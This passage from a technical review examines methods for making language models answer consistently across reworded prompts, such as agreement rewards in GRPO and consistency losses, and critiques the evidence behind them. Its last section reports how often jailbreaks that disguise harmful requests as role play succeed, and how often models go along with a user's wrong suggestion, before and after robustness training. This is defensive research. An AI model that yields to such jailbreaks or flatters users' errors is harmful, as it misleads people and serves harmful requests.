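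The model clearly disagrees with itself, since only 4 of the 12 pairs of answers to different wordings match. But if each wording forms its own group, as in ordinary GRPO, the two rewards in every group are equal and the model learns nothing. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the same blind spot for different views of an image. (Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added an agreement bonus to a correctness reward and kept separate groups. Their model became more consistent, but their comparison with the untrained model does not show how much the bonus contributed.)

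Separate groups can sometimes give nonzero advantages. If the model next answers wording 1 with A and B, and the other wordings as before, A gets a reward of 1/4 and B gets 3/4. Their advantages are −1 and +1, so training makes the model more likely to answer wording 1 with B. The agreement reward therefore needs some variety in the answers to each wording. If the model answers one wording with A 90% of the time, four samples will all be the same about two thirds of the time.

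Pooling all six answers into one group gives nonzero advantages, but they are not very helpful. Under wording 2, A and B get the same positive push although they contradict each other. Under wording 1, A becomes less likely, but nothing determines whether B or a third answer replaces it.

Pooling mainly makes individual updates noisier. It doesn't change the average direction of training, at least before the division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the pooled average instead of a wording's own average shifts the rewards of all answers to that wording by the same amount, and this shift cancels out on average, much as a reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of preference training.

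#### Which answer wins?

Ranking whole sets of answers without an anchor could make two wordings swap their answers, because the comparisons stayed fixed while the model changed. An agreement reward changes with the model. In the earlier example, the model gives A with probability 0.8 under the first wording and 0.3 under the second. The reward pushes each wording towards the answer that is more common under the other, so the first moves towards B and the second towards A. The second wording's preference is weaker, so its probability of A crosses 0.5 first. A is then more common under both wordings, and both move towards A.

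This result comes from a derivation rather than an experiment. It assumes two possible answers, many samples, small training steps and no penalty, and that training on one wording doesn't affect the other. Under these assumptions, when the two wordings favour different answers, the stronger preference always determines the final answer to both. Direct consistency optimization, the method from the earlier cross-language experiments that multiplies the probabilities under two prompts, favours the same answer. A developer using an agreement reward therefore doesn't need to choose an anchor, because the model's strongest preference becomes the anchor, even if it is wrong.

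### Rewarding similar answers

The most thorough test of an agreement reward is *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the American bank Capital One and the University of Maryland. Their system, Con-RAG, uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search component, the retriever, finds five Wikipedia passages for each question, and the language model answers with those passages in its prompt. Rewording a question can therefore change the answer by changing either which passages the retriever finds or how the model responds to them.

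For each training question, the model answers six rewordings four times each, giving 24 answers. A full calculation would compare each answer with all 20 answers to the other wordings. To save time, Con-RAG randomly chooses three of the other wordings and compares the answer with one answer from each, which reduces the comparisons per question from 480 to 72. The paper describes putting all the answers into one group, but its formula subtracts each wording's own average and divides by that wording's standard deviation. Con-RAG therefore measures similarity across wordings but computes advantages within each wording, as in the fourth column of the table above.

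Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the words and short phrases two texts share. "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would score zero. But BLEU takes very little compute, and because it can take many values, the answers to one wording of a prompt seldom all get exactly the same reward.

The reward included correctness only on the four tests with short answers. On those tests, it was the sum of the agreement score and a score for word overlap with the correct answer, weighted equally, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. On the two tests with long answers, ELI5 and Natural Questions, the reward was the agreement score alone, with a small divergence penalty (β = 0.05).

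The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answer pairs that a larger Llama model judged consistent, and the second is accuracy on the original questions. An answer counts as correct on the short tests if it is an exact match, and on the long ones if the larger model judges it correct.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
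| TriviaQA | 77.8 / 56.0 | 58.2 / 24.0 | 91.3 / 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 / 37.0 | 70.5 / 39.7 | 73.6 / 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 / 28.0 | 66.2 / 33.0 | 77.8 / 39.0 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 / 8.0 | 69.3 / 22.0 | 72.3 / 23.0 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 62.8 / 74.0 | 40.8 / 51.0 | 72.7 / 78.0 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2 / 61.0 | 36.2 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 59.0 |

Con-RAG made the model more consistent on all six tests and more accurate on five. The paper gives no error bars, and nearly all of its accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests each test had about 100 questions. If so, chance could easily explain the accuracy changes on the two long tests, but not the 21-point gain on TriviaQA.

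The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less convincing than it looks because the fine-tuned model is easy to beat. Fine-tuning on reworded questions and their reference answers more than halved the model's accuracy on TriviaQA. The researchers attribute its poor results to a loss that penalises every phrasing except the reference's. They also adapted the two earlier methods for training on rewordings, Chain of Guidance and consistency alignment, to retrieval and tried them on the long tests. Both left the model less consistent and less accurate than before training. The untrained model is therefore the more informative baseline on those tests, and Con-RAG improved on its consistency by 6 to 10 points.

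#### The model or the retriever?

On average, the passages found for two rewordings of a question overlapped by only 27 to 52%, depending on the test. To isolate the language model's effect on consistency, the researchers gave it the same passages for every wording. Con-RAG still raised consistency on every test, by 4.5 points on TriviaQA (from 88.5 to 93.0%) and by 23 points on MuSiQue (from 69.7 to 92.7%). These results bear most directly on rewording in general, because only the wording of the question changed.

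When each wording of a question retrieved its own passages, Con-RAG improved consistency most on questions whose passages differed most. Consistency rose from 41.5% to 55.2% on the Natural Questions items with the least passage overlap, and from 64.9% to 67.5% on those with the most. The model apparently learned to rely less on the particular passages it received.

#### Agreement without an answer key

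In a separate experiment on TriviaQA, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, with each part of the reward on its own:

| Reward | Consistency | Accuracy (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0 | 42.0 |
| Agreement only | 79.0 | 51.5 |
| Correctness only | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Both | 81.8 | 60.0 |

Rewarding agreement alone improved accuracy almost as much as rewarding correctness alone. The researchers suggest that rewarding agreement mostly favours correct answers because these tend to recur across wordings and passages, whereas invented ones vary. Majority anchoring relies on the same assumption.

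The agreement-only result also depended partly on correct answers. When the researchers had a language model write rewordings for the short tests, they showed it the correct answer and required each rewording to have that same answer. Without the answer, the rewordings drifted in meaning. For example, "What nationality was Person X?" became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?". On HotpotQA, the untrained model scored 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with the answer and 27.4% on rewordings written without it. The training reward contained no correct answers, but the paraphrase groups for the short tests depended on them. For the two long tests, neither the reward nor the rewordings used correct answers.

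On Natural Questions, the researchers also compared Con-RAG with ordinary GRPO, which they rewarded for overlap with a reference answer. Ordinary GRPO reached 47.5% consistency and 52% accuracy, compared with 59.3% and 59% for Con-RAG. They conclude that mutual agreement is the better signal. But ordinary GRPO fell below the untrained model on both measures, so its reward was probably unsuitable, because a long answer can be correct yet share few words with the reference. The comparison does not show that rewarding agreement would work better than rewarding a good measure of correctness.

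#### Cheap and costly similarity

A model could earn a high BLEU reward by using the same stock phrases in every answer, without agreeing more often on the facts. To test for this, the researchers repeated the Natural Questions training with BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare words by meaning. Judged consistency was almost the same with BERTScore as with BLEU (60.1% against 59.3%), as was accuracy (60% against 59%), but overlap in wording was lower (18.5% against 22.8%). The gain in consistency therefore does not seem to depend on rewarding identical phrasing.

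Using BERTScore raised the graphics processors' power draw by 37%, from 459 to 629 watts. The paper does not report whether training time also changed, so total energy use may have risen by more or less than that. The researchers consider a language model judge too resource-intensive because training needs hundreds of comparisons at every step.

### Rewarding similar entropy

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) reward a much weaker kind of similarity. They want companies' chatbots to give everyone the same information, and test this with advice on jobs and investments. Their prompt pairs differ only in the user's gender, as in "What colleges should I choose for a Master's in AI. I am a boy" and the same question ending in "girl". The second prompt states a different fact about the user,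 so it is not quite a rewording of the first. The researchers treat that fact as irrelevant to the answer, which is reasonable for this question but not for every request for advice.

They compute the entropy of the words in each response, which is higher when the response uses many different words and repeats few of them. The reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

reward = α × entropy of the response + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy gap between the paired responses)

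Both quantities are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first part of the reward favours varied, supposedly informative responses, and the second favours pairs whose entropies are close. The reward does not depend on whether the responses are correct.

The meaning of the response doesn't affect the reward either. "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January" and "The Earth is closest to the Sun in July" have the same entropy, because each repeats only the word "the". A model could therefore give contradictory advice to men and women and still receive the maximum consistency reward.

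It is unclear how the researchers formed the groups. Their equations average over the answers to all the equivalent prompts, which would put the answers to both versions in one group, but the training settings list six answers per prompt, as in ordinary GRPO.

They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 250 steps and compared it with the untrained model on held-out questions:

| Topic | Model | Entropy, male version | Entropy, female version | p-value of the difference |
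|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Untrained | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | After GRPO | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment | Untrained | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investment | After GRPO | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training (at the usual threshold of 0.05), so the experiment began without clear evidence of the fault it was meant to correct. Showing that training reduced the gap would also require a test of the change itself, and a rise in the p-value is not such a test. The results for single questions look much like noise, because the difference was significant for three of 51 questions before training and two afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

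The abstract of the paper's first version, from December 2025, claims that GRPO reduced variability more effectively than fine-tuning or changes to how the model samples words, but the experiments tested neither alternative. The abstract of the 2026 revision claims an improvement only over the untrained model, which is the comparison the researchers made. Given the reward and the size of the effects, the study provides little evidence that GRPO can make a model's advice consistent.

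### Rewarding correct answers to related questions

*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) again makes correctness the main goal and uses more loosely related prompts. It trains on *cohorts* of questions that need the same reasoning steps but have different facts and often different answers. One cohort includes "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" and "Are Super Size Me and Amy both documentary films that involve America?". Agreement between the answers would be the wrong goal here, since the correct answer may be yes to one question and no to another.

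The model is given a template, "Are Film1 and Film2 both DocumentaryType films that involve Country?", and writes a short program that looks up simple facts and combines them, rather than answering the questions directly. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, answers the lookups and refuses any that need more than one step. The same program runs on all six questions in the cohort, which guarantees that the reasoning is identical.

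The program earns 0.2 for each correct answer and 0.6 for using more than one lookup. It loses 0.6 for using none and 0.1 for each question on which the second model refused a lookup. In the cohort version, the points for correct answers count only if at least four of the six answers are correct. Ye and colleagues compare this with a version that always counts them. The GRPO groups are ordinary, each with five programs for one template.

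The four-of-six rule creates new cases of equal rewards. If the programs in a group get one, two or three questions right, they all receive no reward for correctness, even when some got more right than others. The version without the rule can learn from that difference.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 5,000 questions from five datasets and their variants. On the stricter of their two measures, a program passes if it gets at least five of six questions right. The averages over the five datasets are:

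| Training | Programs that pass (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 500 correct programs | 19.5 |
| GRPO on the original questions only | 22.2 |
| GRPO on cohorts, every correct answer counts | 23.0 |
| GRPO on cohorts, at least four of six must be correct | 23.5 |

About three quarters of the total gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the original questions. The related questions added 0.8 points and the four-of-six rule another 0.6. Ye and colleagues report margins of error of 2 to 4 points for most individual datasets, and the two cohort versions don't differ by more than that on any of the five. The rule did better in a small human study, in which two annotators compared programs for 100 questions. They preferred the program from the model trained with the rule in 47 cases, the one from the model trained without it in 30, and the fine-tuned model's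 in 23.

The paper's title refers to consistency, but its reward and tests measure the number of correct answers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning helps a small model write general programs than that rewarding a whole cohort makes the model more consistent.

### Keeping invariance out of the reward

Developers can also use the reward only to measure correctness and add a separate loss term to discourage sensitivity to wording. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They vary the template, meaning the instructions around the question (such as how to format the answer), but keep the image and question the same.

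The PIRL method first changes the reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for everything else, so a correct answer in the wrong format counts the same as a wrong answer. PIRL gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if it finds no answer in that format. It also adds a bonus of at most 0.01 for closeness in meaning to the correct answer, so a group of wrong answers need not have exactly equal rewards.

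The invariance comes from deliberately bad prompts. A language model turns its instructions into vectors before processing them. PIRL nudges these vectors, within a small fixed distance, in the direction that lowers the expected reward most. It then penalises the model for choosing its next word differently under the nudged instructions than under the normal ones:

loss = GRPO loss + λ × difference between the word probabilities under the two versions

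The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty adjusts only the probabilities under the nudged instructions, using those under the normal instructions as the reference. Unlike an agreement reward, this penalty does not vanish when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Each GRPO group still consists of several answers to one prompt.

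Tang and colleagues trained two open models on school science, medical and legal questions. They then tested the models with the training template and with templates drawn at random from up to 15 others with the same meaning. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, first for the training template and then for the varied ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 → 49.9 | 55.4 → 55.8 |
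| GRPO, one template | 52.2 → 49.2 | 57.5 → 56.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5 → 50.4 | 57.0 → 56.1 |
| PIRL | 52.8 → 52.7 | 58.4 → 57.8 |

Changing the template did not lower the untrained models' accuracy. Training with ordinary GRPO made the models sensitive to the template, and on the older model a change of template erased the entire accuracy gain from training. With PIRL, both models kept nearly all of their gain. Tang and colleagues report only average accuracy, not how often the answers to two templates agreed.

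It is also uncertain how much the penalty contributed, because PIRL trains on the same five templates as the third row. In an ablation on the science tests, training with the new reward and the five templates, but without the nudged prompts, left accuracy unchanged when the template varied. The full method raised it by 0.6 points, but Tang and colleagues regard differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive. They acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the effect of either addition from that of training on several templates.

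## Does a consistency signal add anything to training on many wordings?

Most of the methods described so far change several things at once. They show the model extra wordings, often train it for longer, and reward agreement or penalise disagreement. Any of these changes could explain a gain. For instance, the ranking stage of consistency alignment added 3.4 points of consistency, but it also ran through the training tasks three more times.

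The simplest rival explanation for the gains from a consistency signal is *data augmentation*, training on altered copies of the same examples. Developers of image classifiers have long trained on cropped and flipped copies of each picture, and the classifiers learn to ignore cropping and flipping even though no term in the loss compares two copies. Training on many wordings might work the same way. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* lists implicit data augmentation as one reason its agreement reward improves accuracy. Pres and colleagues concede that in some versions of self-consistency training the main benefit is extra training data that is easy to produce, and that a consistent model is only a bonus.

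Three comparisons would separate these causes:

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| One wording with extra training steps, against one wording without them | Longer training |
| Many wordings, against one wording with the same number of steps | Variety of wording |
| Many wordings plus a consistency signal, against the same wordings without it | The consistency signal |

Each comparison also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by as much as two methods do.

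### Many templates, with and without a consistency term

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, made all three comparisons, though only on their smaller models. They fine-tuned four pretrained models without instruction training (Qwen3 0.6B and 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering and summarisation. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task absent from the training data, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

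The wordings are templates from PromptSource, a public collection. One test item gives the sentence "My view of the movie screen was blocked" and two possible causes, a whispering couple and a tall person in front. One template asks for the most plausible cause, and another asks for help choosing between two options. Some templates also change the layout or the order of the options, so these differ more than plain rewordings do.

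The researchers compared four ways of feeding templates to the model. They trained it in batches of 256 examples and updated its parameters once per batch.

- *Single* uses one template per dataset, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- *All shuffled* mixes all templates and examples at random.
- *All in one batch* puts every template of an example into the same batch.
- *One at a time* uses only one template in each batch.

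They also tested two methods that add a consistency term to the loss. PPCL comes from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024). It trains on two wordings of a prompt together:

loss = prediction loss on wording 1 + prediction loss on wording 2 + λ × divergence between the two outputs

The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities lie from their average. In bits, it runs from 0 when the sets are identical to 1 when they give probability to entirely different outputs. It is 0.19 for the model that answers A with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.3 under another.

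CoIN, from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. It adds a term to the training loss that makes these states more similar for prompts with the same meaning and less similar for prompts that look alike but mean different things. For the question about the Earth's orbit, it would move the states for the two wordings closer together and away from the state for "When is the Earth farthest from the Sun?".

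PPCL and CoIN both need wordings that have the same expected output, but templates for the same dataset don't always meet this requirement. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore used the largest matching set of templates for each dataset and dropped datasets with fewer than three. By their published counts, this left 38 datasets and about two thirds of the templates. They also trained a model on exactly these templates without a consistency term. This model is the right control for both methods.

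The table gives ROUGE-L scores (overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1), first for the average template and then for the worst.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Single, five passes | 0.519 / 0.354 | 0.494 / 0.242 | – | – |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
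| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| Control for PPCL and CoIN | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

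Longer training explains part of the gain on the small models. Five passes over the single-template data, roughly as many steps as the multi-template runs took, raised the worst-template score from 0.308 to 0.354 on Qwen3 0.6B and from 0.210 to 0.242 on Llama 3.2 1B. This is about half of the gain from shuffling all templates on the Qwen model and about a third on the Llama model. The rest seems to come from the variety of wordings. Using one template per batch helped more than shuffling, raising the worst-template score on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.363.

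Results for the larger models are more mixed. Varied templates helped Qwen3 8B on its worst template but hurt Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 0.519 to between 0.458 and 0.493. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that Llama already did well after ordinary fine-tuning and learned little after the first 1,000 steps.

Subtracting the control's scores from those of PPCL and CoIN gives the effect of the consistency term itself, here in hundredths:

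| Added term | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCL, average template | −2.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| PPCL, worst template | −4.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| CoIN, average template | −2.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| CoIN, worst template | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +5.7 |

Averaged over the four models, the difference in every row is within about one point of zero. The only large gain is from CoIN on Llama 3.1 8B's worst template, where it scored highest of any method. CoIN may mainly have prevented the damage that varied templates did to this model, since it scored only 1.1 points above single-template training. Sadrieh and Štefánik report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

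The results also depend on how the models are scored. When the models ranked a given list of answers instead of writing one, PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 58.7% correct against 56.4% for *all shuffled*. On Qwen3 8B, all methods were within 0.3 points of each other by this measure.

No method came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst templates, which was still 40 to 57% of performance. Judging by the published scores, the gap was largest with single-template training and smallest with *all in one batch*, partly because *all in one batch* did worse on the best template.

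#### Do templates pull the model in different directions?

To see why the composition of a batch matters, Sadrieh and Štefánik examined gradients, which give the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would reduce the loss. They trained the two Llama models with *all in one batch* and computed a separate gradient for each template. The gradients of at least two templates had opposite directions in 57% of the smaller model's parameters and 64% of the larger model's trainable parameters. Averaging these gradients cancels out 18 to 20% of their size. Training on one template at a time avoids this cancellation within a batch.

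These percentages overstate the disagreement between templates, because a parameter counts as conflicting even if only one template's gradient points the other way. If the directions were random, five templates would conflict on 94% of parameters. The gradients of two templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they agreed more than they disagreed. The conflict was strongest in the model's first layers and weakened towards the last, which is consistent with it coming from surface wording.

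Gradient conflict is probably not the whole explanation. *One at a time* also makes the opposing changes, but in successive updates. On the two small models, *all in one batch* did slightly better on the worst template, although it did worse on the best one. Nobody has tested whether reducing the conflict directly would make a model less sensitive to wording.

#### Why the added terms did not help

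PPCL and CoIN could have failed because training did not optimise their extra terms, or because optimising them did not help. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked by measuring the quantity that each term targets. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between outputs under different templates was:

| Training | New examples of the training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
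| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

On the training tasks, varied templates alone removed most of the divergence, and PPCL removed a little more. On unseen tasks, both left the model less consistent than single-template training did. With the 8B models, varied templates did reduce divergence on unseen tasks, by about a fifth or more, but PPCL was hardly better than the other multi-template methods, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was worse than *all in one batch*. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which seems to be a longer account of the same experiments, concludes that PPCL enforces agreement only within the training distribution. It also notes that the expected answers are short, so the first piece of output dominates the measurement. The result may not hold for long answers.

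CoIN failed for a different reason. Its consistency term compares hidden states at the end of the correct answer, where it separated prompts by meaning very well, even on unseen tasks, with a contrast of 0.74 to 0.79 against at most 0.06 for any other method. But at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, the contrast on Llama 3.2 1B was only 0.21, lower than the 0.26 from training on one template at a time. The model had learned to recognise equivalent prompts after reading the correct answer, which isn't available when it generates its own.

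These results cover two model families up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly tasks with short answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of PPCL's term only on the two small models and used CoIN's settings from the original paper unchanged. More tuning might narrow the gaps, although the measurements suggest that the terms were already strong enough to have an effect. They also tested only one method of each type. None of the methods used preference pairs or reinforcement learning, so the study is indirect evidence about preference training.

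### Smaller comparisons on the same rewordings

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) added a consistency term to the training of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Across 250 paired trials, paraphrasing the instruction lowered the success rate by 4.0 points after training on paraphrases alone. When training also included the consistency term, paraphrasing lowered the success rate by 2.8 points with a high weight on the term and raised it by 1.2 points with a low weight. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

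Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, compared a consistency loss with plain data augmentation for chatbots. They had a language model paraphrase 10,000 user requests. They trained one version of the chatbot on the paraphrases as ordinary examples, and used the same paraphrases to train another to produce more similar outputs for each request and its paraphrase.

Fu and Barez also introduced a third approach, *latent adversarial paraphrasing* (LAP), which alters the model's hidden states as it processes a request instead of using written paraphrases. For each request, LAP searches for the largest alteration that barely changes how well the model predicts the desired answer, then trains the model to give that answer despite the alteration. They chose this approach because the paraphrases that hurt an earlier model most tended to have hidden states far from those of the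 original request (a rank correlation of 0.36 between the distance and the loss in quality).

The test has 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against GPT-4's. The table gives the win rates in per cent, first for the worst wording of each request and then for the average wording.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B (40 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
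| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 / 15.4 | 0.0 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 13.2 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 1.8 / 13.8 | 1.6 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 13.3 |
| Same paraphrases, consistency loss | 3.1 / 11.6 | 1.0 / 10.5 | 1.4 / 13.0 |
| LAP | 2.0 / 15.5 | 1.6 / 14.1 | 4.0 / 14.1 |

Compared with plain augmentation, the consistency loss raised the worst-wording score for one model and lowered it for the other two. It lowered the average score for all three. LAP had the best average in every column. But one point on the worst-wording score corresponds to about one of the 100 requests, and a second table in the paper lists LAP's worst-wording score on Llama 3 8B as 5.0 instead of 2.0. This unexplained discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between methods.

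Fu and Barez also tested ordinary DPO as a later training step. On Llama 3 8B, applying DPO after ordinary fine-tuning raised the win rate from 1.4 to 4.8% for the worst wording and from 15.4 to 24.6% on average. The gain for the worst wording was larger than with any of the robustness methods in the main test. But the win rate for the best wording rose from 47.2 to 61.0%, so the gap between best and worst grew. When LAP came before DPO, the average reached 31.5%, but the rate for the worst wording was almost the same, at 5.1%.

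#### Training a model to paraphrase first

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models a routine. Before choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question, the model restates the question in its own words and checks that the same option is still correct. The test has three wordings of each question, and the consistency score depends on how much accuracy varies between them:

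score = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings)

A rise of 1 in the score means the average deviation has halved. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 2.19 to 2.63, as its average deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B gained less, with Mistral rising from 2.66 to 2.85 and Qwen3 from 2.85 to 2.92. On mathematics, Llama also became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent.

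Two features of the experiment make these gains hard to interpret. The fine-tuned models received the instruction to paraphrase first during testing as well as training, whereas the original models received an ordinary prompt, so the instruction alone might have helped. Choi also built the test from questions that Llama 3.1 8B reliably answered correctly under some wordings but not others. A model tested on questions chosen for its inconsistency will tend to look more consistent after almost any change, and Llama did show the largest gain on general knowledge.

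### A bonus for agreement in reinforcement learning

Jiang and Zhai come closest to isolating the effect of an agreement reward. In their puzzles, the model reads statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must say whether one named person is in front of another. They reword a puzzle by turning some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling the order. The answer is always yes or no, and a program determines which is correct.

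They trained Qwen3.5 9B with GRPO. Each training batch contained one puzzle in four versions, and the model answered each version four times. A correct answer earned 1 point, with an agreement bonus on top:

reward = correctness + ½ × max(0, agreement − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement is again the share of the other versions that get the same answer, and the chance level depends on how often the model answers yes across all versions of the puzzle.

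Training greatly improved the model, but the consistency bonus had no effect. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the model answers one version of the question with two yeses and two noes and the other versions with nine yeses and three noes. With the bonus, each yes earns 1.09 instead of 1, and each no still earns 0. GRPO's rescaling removes this difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the bonus. The same happens in every group, because two possible answers give only two different rewards and the bonus is too small to put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. In the training logs, the updates pointed in the same direction as they would have without the bonus.

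Only 28 of 600 steps in one training run and 31 in the other changed the model, because in the remaining steps, all four answers to each version of the prompt were the same.

Jiang and Zhai then changed the method so that the bonus could matter. They pooled all 16 answers to a puzzle into one group, subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, and let the bonus become negative. They trained this version twice with the bonus and twice without it. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer to two versions of a puzzle, for twelve relations whose wording they had kept out of training.

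| Training | First run (%) | Second run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | – |
| Original method (bonus without effect) | 83.5 | 81.3 |
| Pooled groups, no bonus | 82.8 | 81.5 |
| Pooled groups, with bonus | 84.6 | 81.7 |

The consistency bonus added 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in the other. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed the results by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so two runs are not enough to show that the bonus helps. The bonus also hardly changed what the model learned. On the steps where it had any influence, it turned the vector of advantages by only about 3 degrees. When the model's answers to a puzzle differed, the majority answer was nearly always correct, so rewarding agreement amounted to rewarding correctness again.

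The reward for correctness alone thus produced almost all of the improvement, and the improvement carried over to new vocabulary. In the first run with the original method, accuracy on the twelve held-out relations rose from 61.4% to 87.6% for the original puzzles and from 60.2% to 83.7% for the reworded ones. On the nine relations that shared no part of a phrase with the training data, agreement rose from 59.9% to 82.1%.

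Part of that improvement comes from the model answering less randomly. On the held-out relation "in front of/behind", the untrained model gave the same answer to an identical prompt 64.8% of the time and to a reworded one 57.3% of the time. In the first run, training raised these figures to 93.7% and 73.3%, so the gap between them grew from 7.5 to 20.4 percentage points. For lines of 256 or more people, the model's answers to the original and reworded prompts agreed less often than expected by chance, given its overall rates of yes and no.

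Jiang and Zhai also tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of versions, with and without a Jensen–Shannon term like PPCL's. The models scored 100% on the relations used in training. On "in front of/behind", which was not used in training, agreement was 58.0% without the term and 58.3% with it, compared with 57.3% for the untrained model. The small difference is weak evidence against the term, because the paired training itself barely carried over to the new relation. The supervised and GRPO runs used different data and amounts of training, so they don't show which method is better in general.

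An agreement reward may add more when answers are open-ended. In the Con-RAG experiment on TriviaQA, adding it to a correctness reward raised consistency by nearly seven points. Con-RAG's similarity score can rate two wrong answers, or two partly correct ones, differently, and the difference remains after GRPO rescales the rewards. This can't happen in a yes-or-no task. The gain is uncertain, though, because it was measured without repeated runs, and Jiang and Zhai's results varied between random seeds.

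### Matching answers or internal states

Irpan and colleagues tested DPO on prompts with a misleading remark, but they mainly compared two other ways of making a model ignore added text. The first, *output-level* training, is the supervised fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which teaches the model to answer the altered prompt as it answered the clean one. This is data augmentation with the model's own answers, since no term in the loss compares the two prompts.

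*Activation-level* training penalises the squared difference between the model's hidden states on the altered prompt and the original model's states on the clean prompt, at every layer. It never trains on an answer, so any improvement must come from the consistency signal. The idea came from a test on Gemma 2 2B, in which the researchers copied the clean prompt's states into the model while it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the states of a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

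They tested both methods on wrong suggestions and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of the time each model avoided the wrong suggestion. The last four show the percentage of the time a jailbreak succeeded on ClearHarm, a test of harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids: before | Output-level | Activation-level | Jailbreaks: before | Output-level | Activation-level | DPO |
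|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 5.6 |
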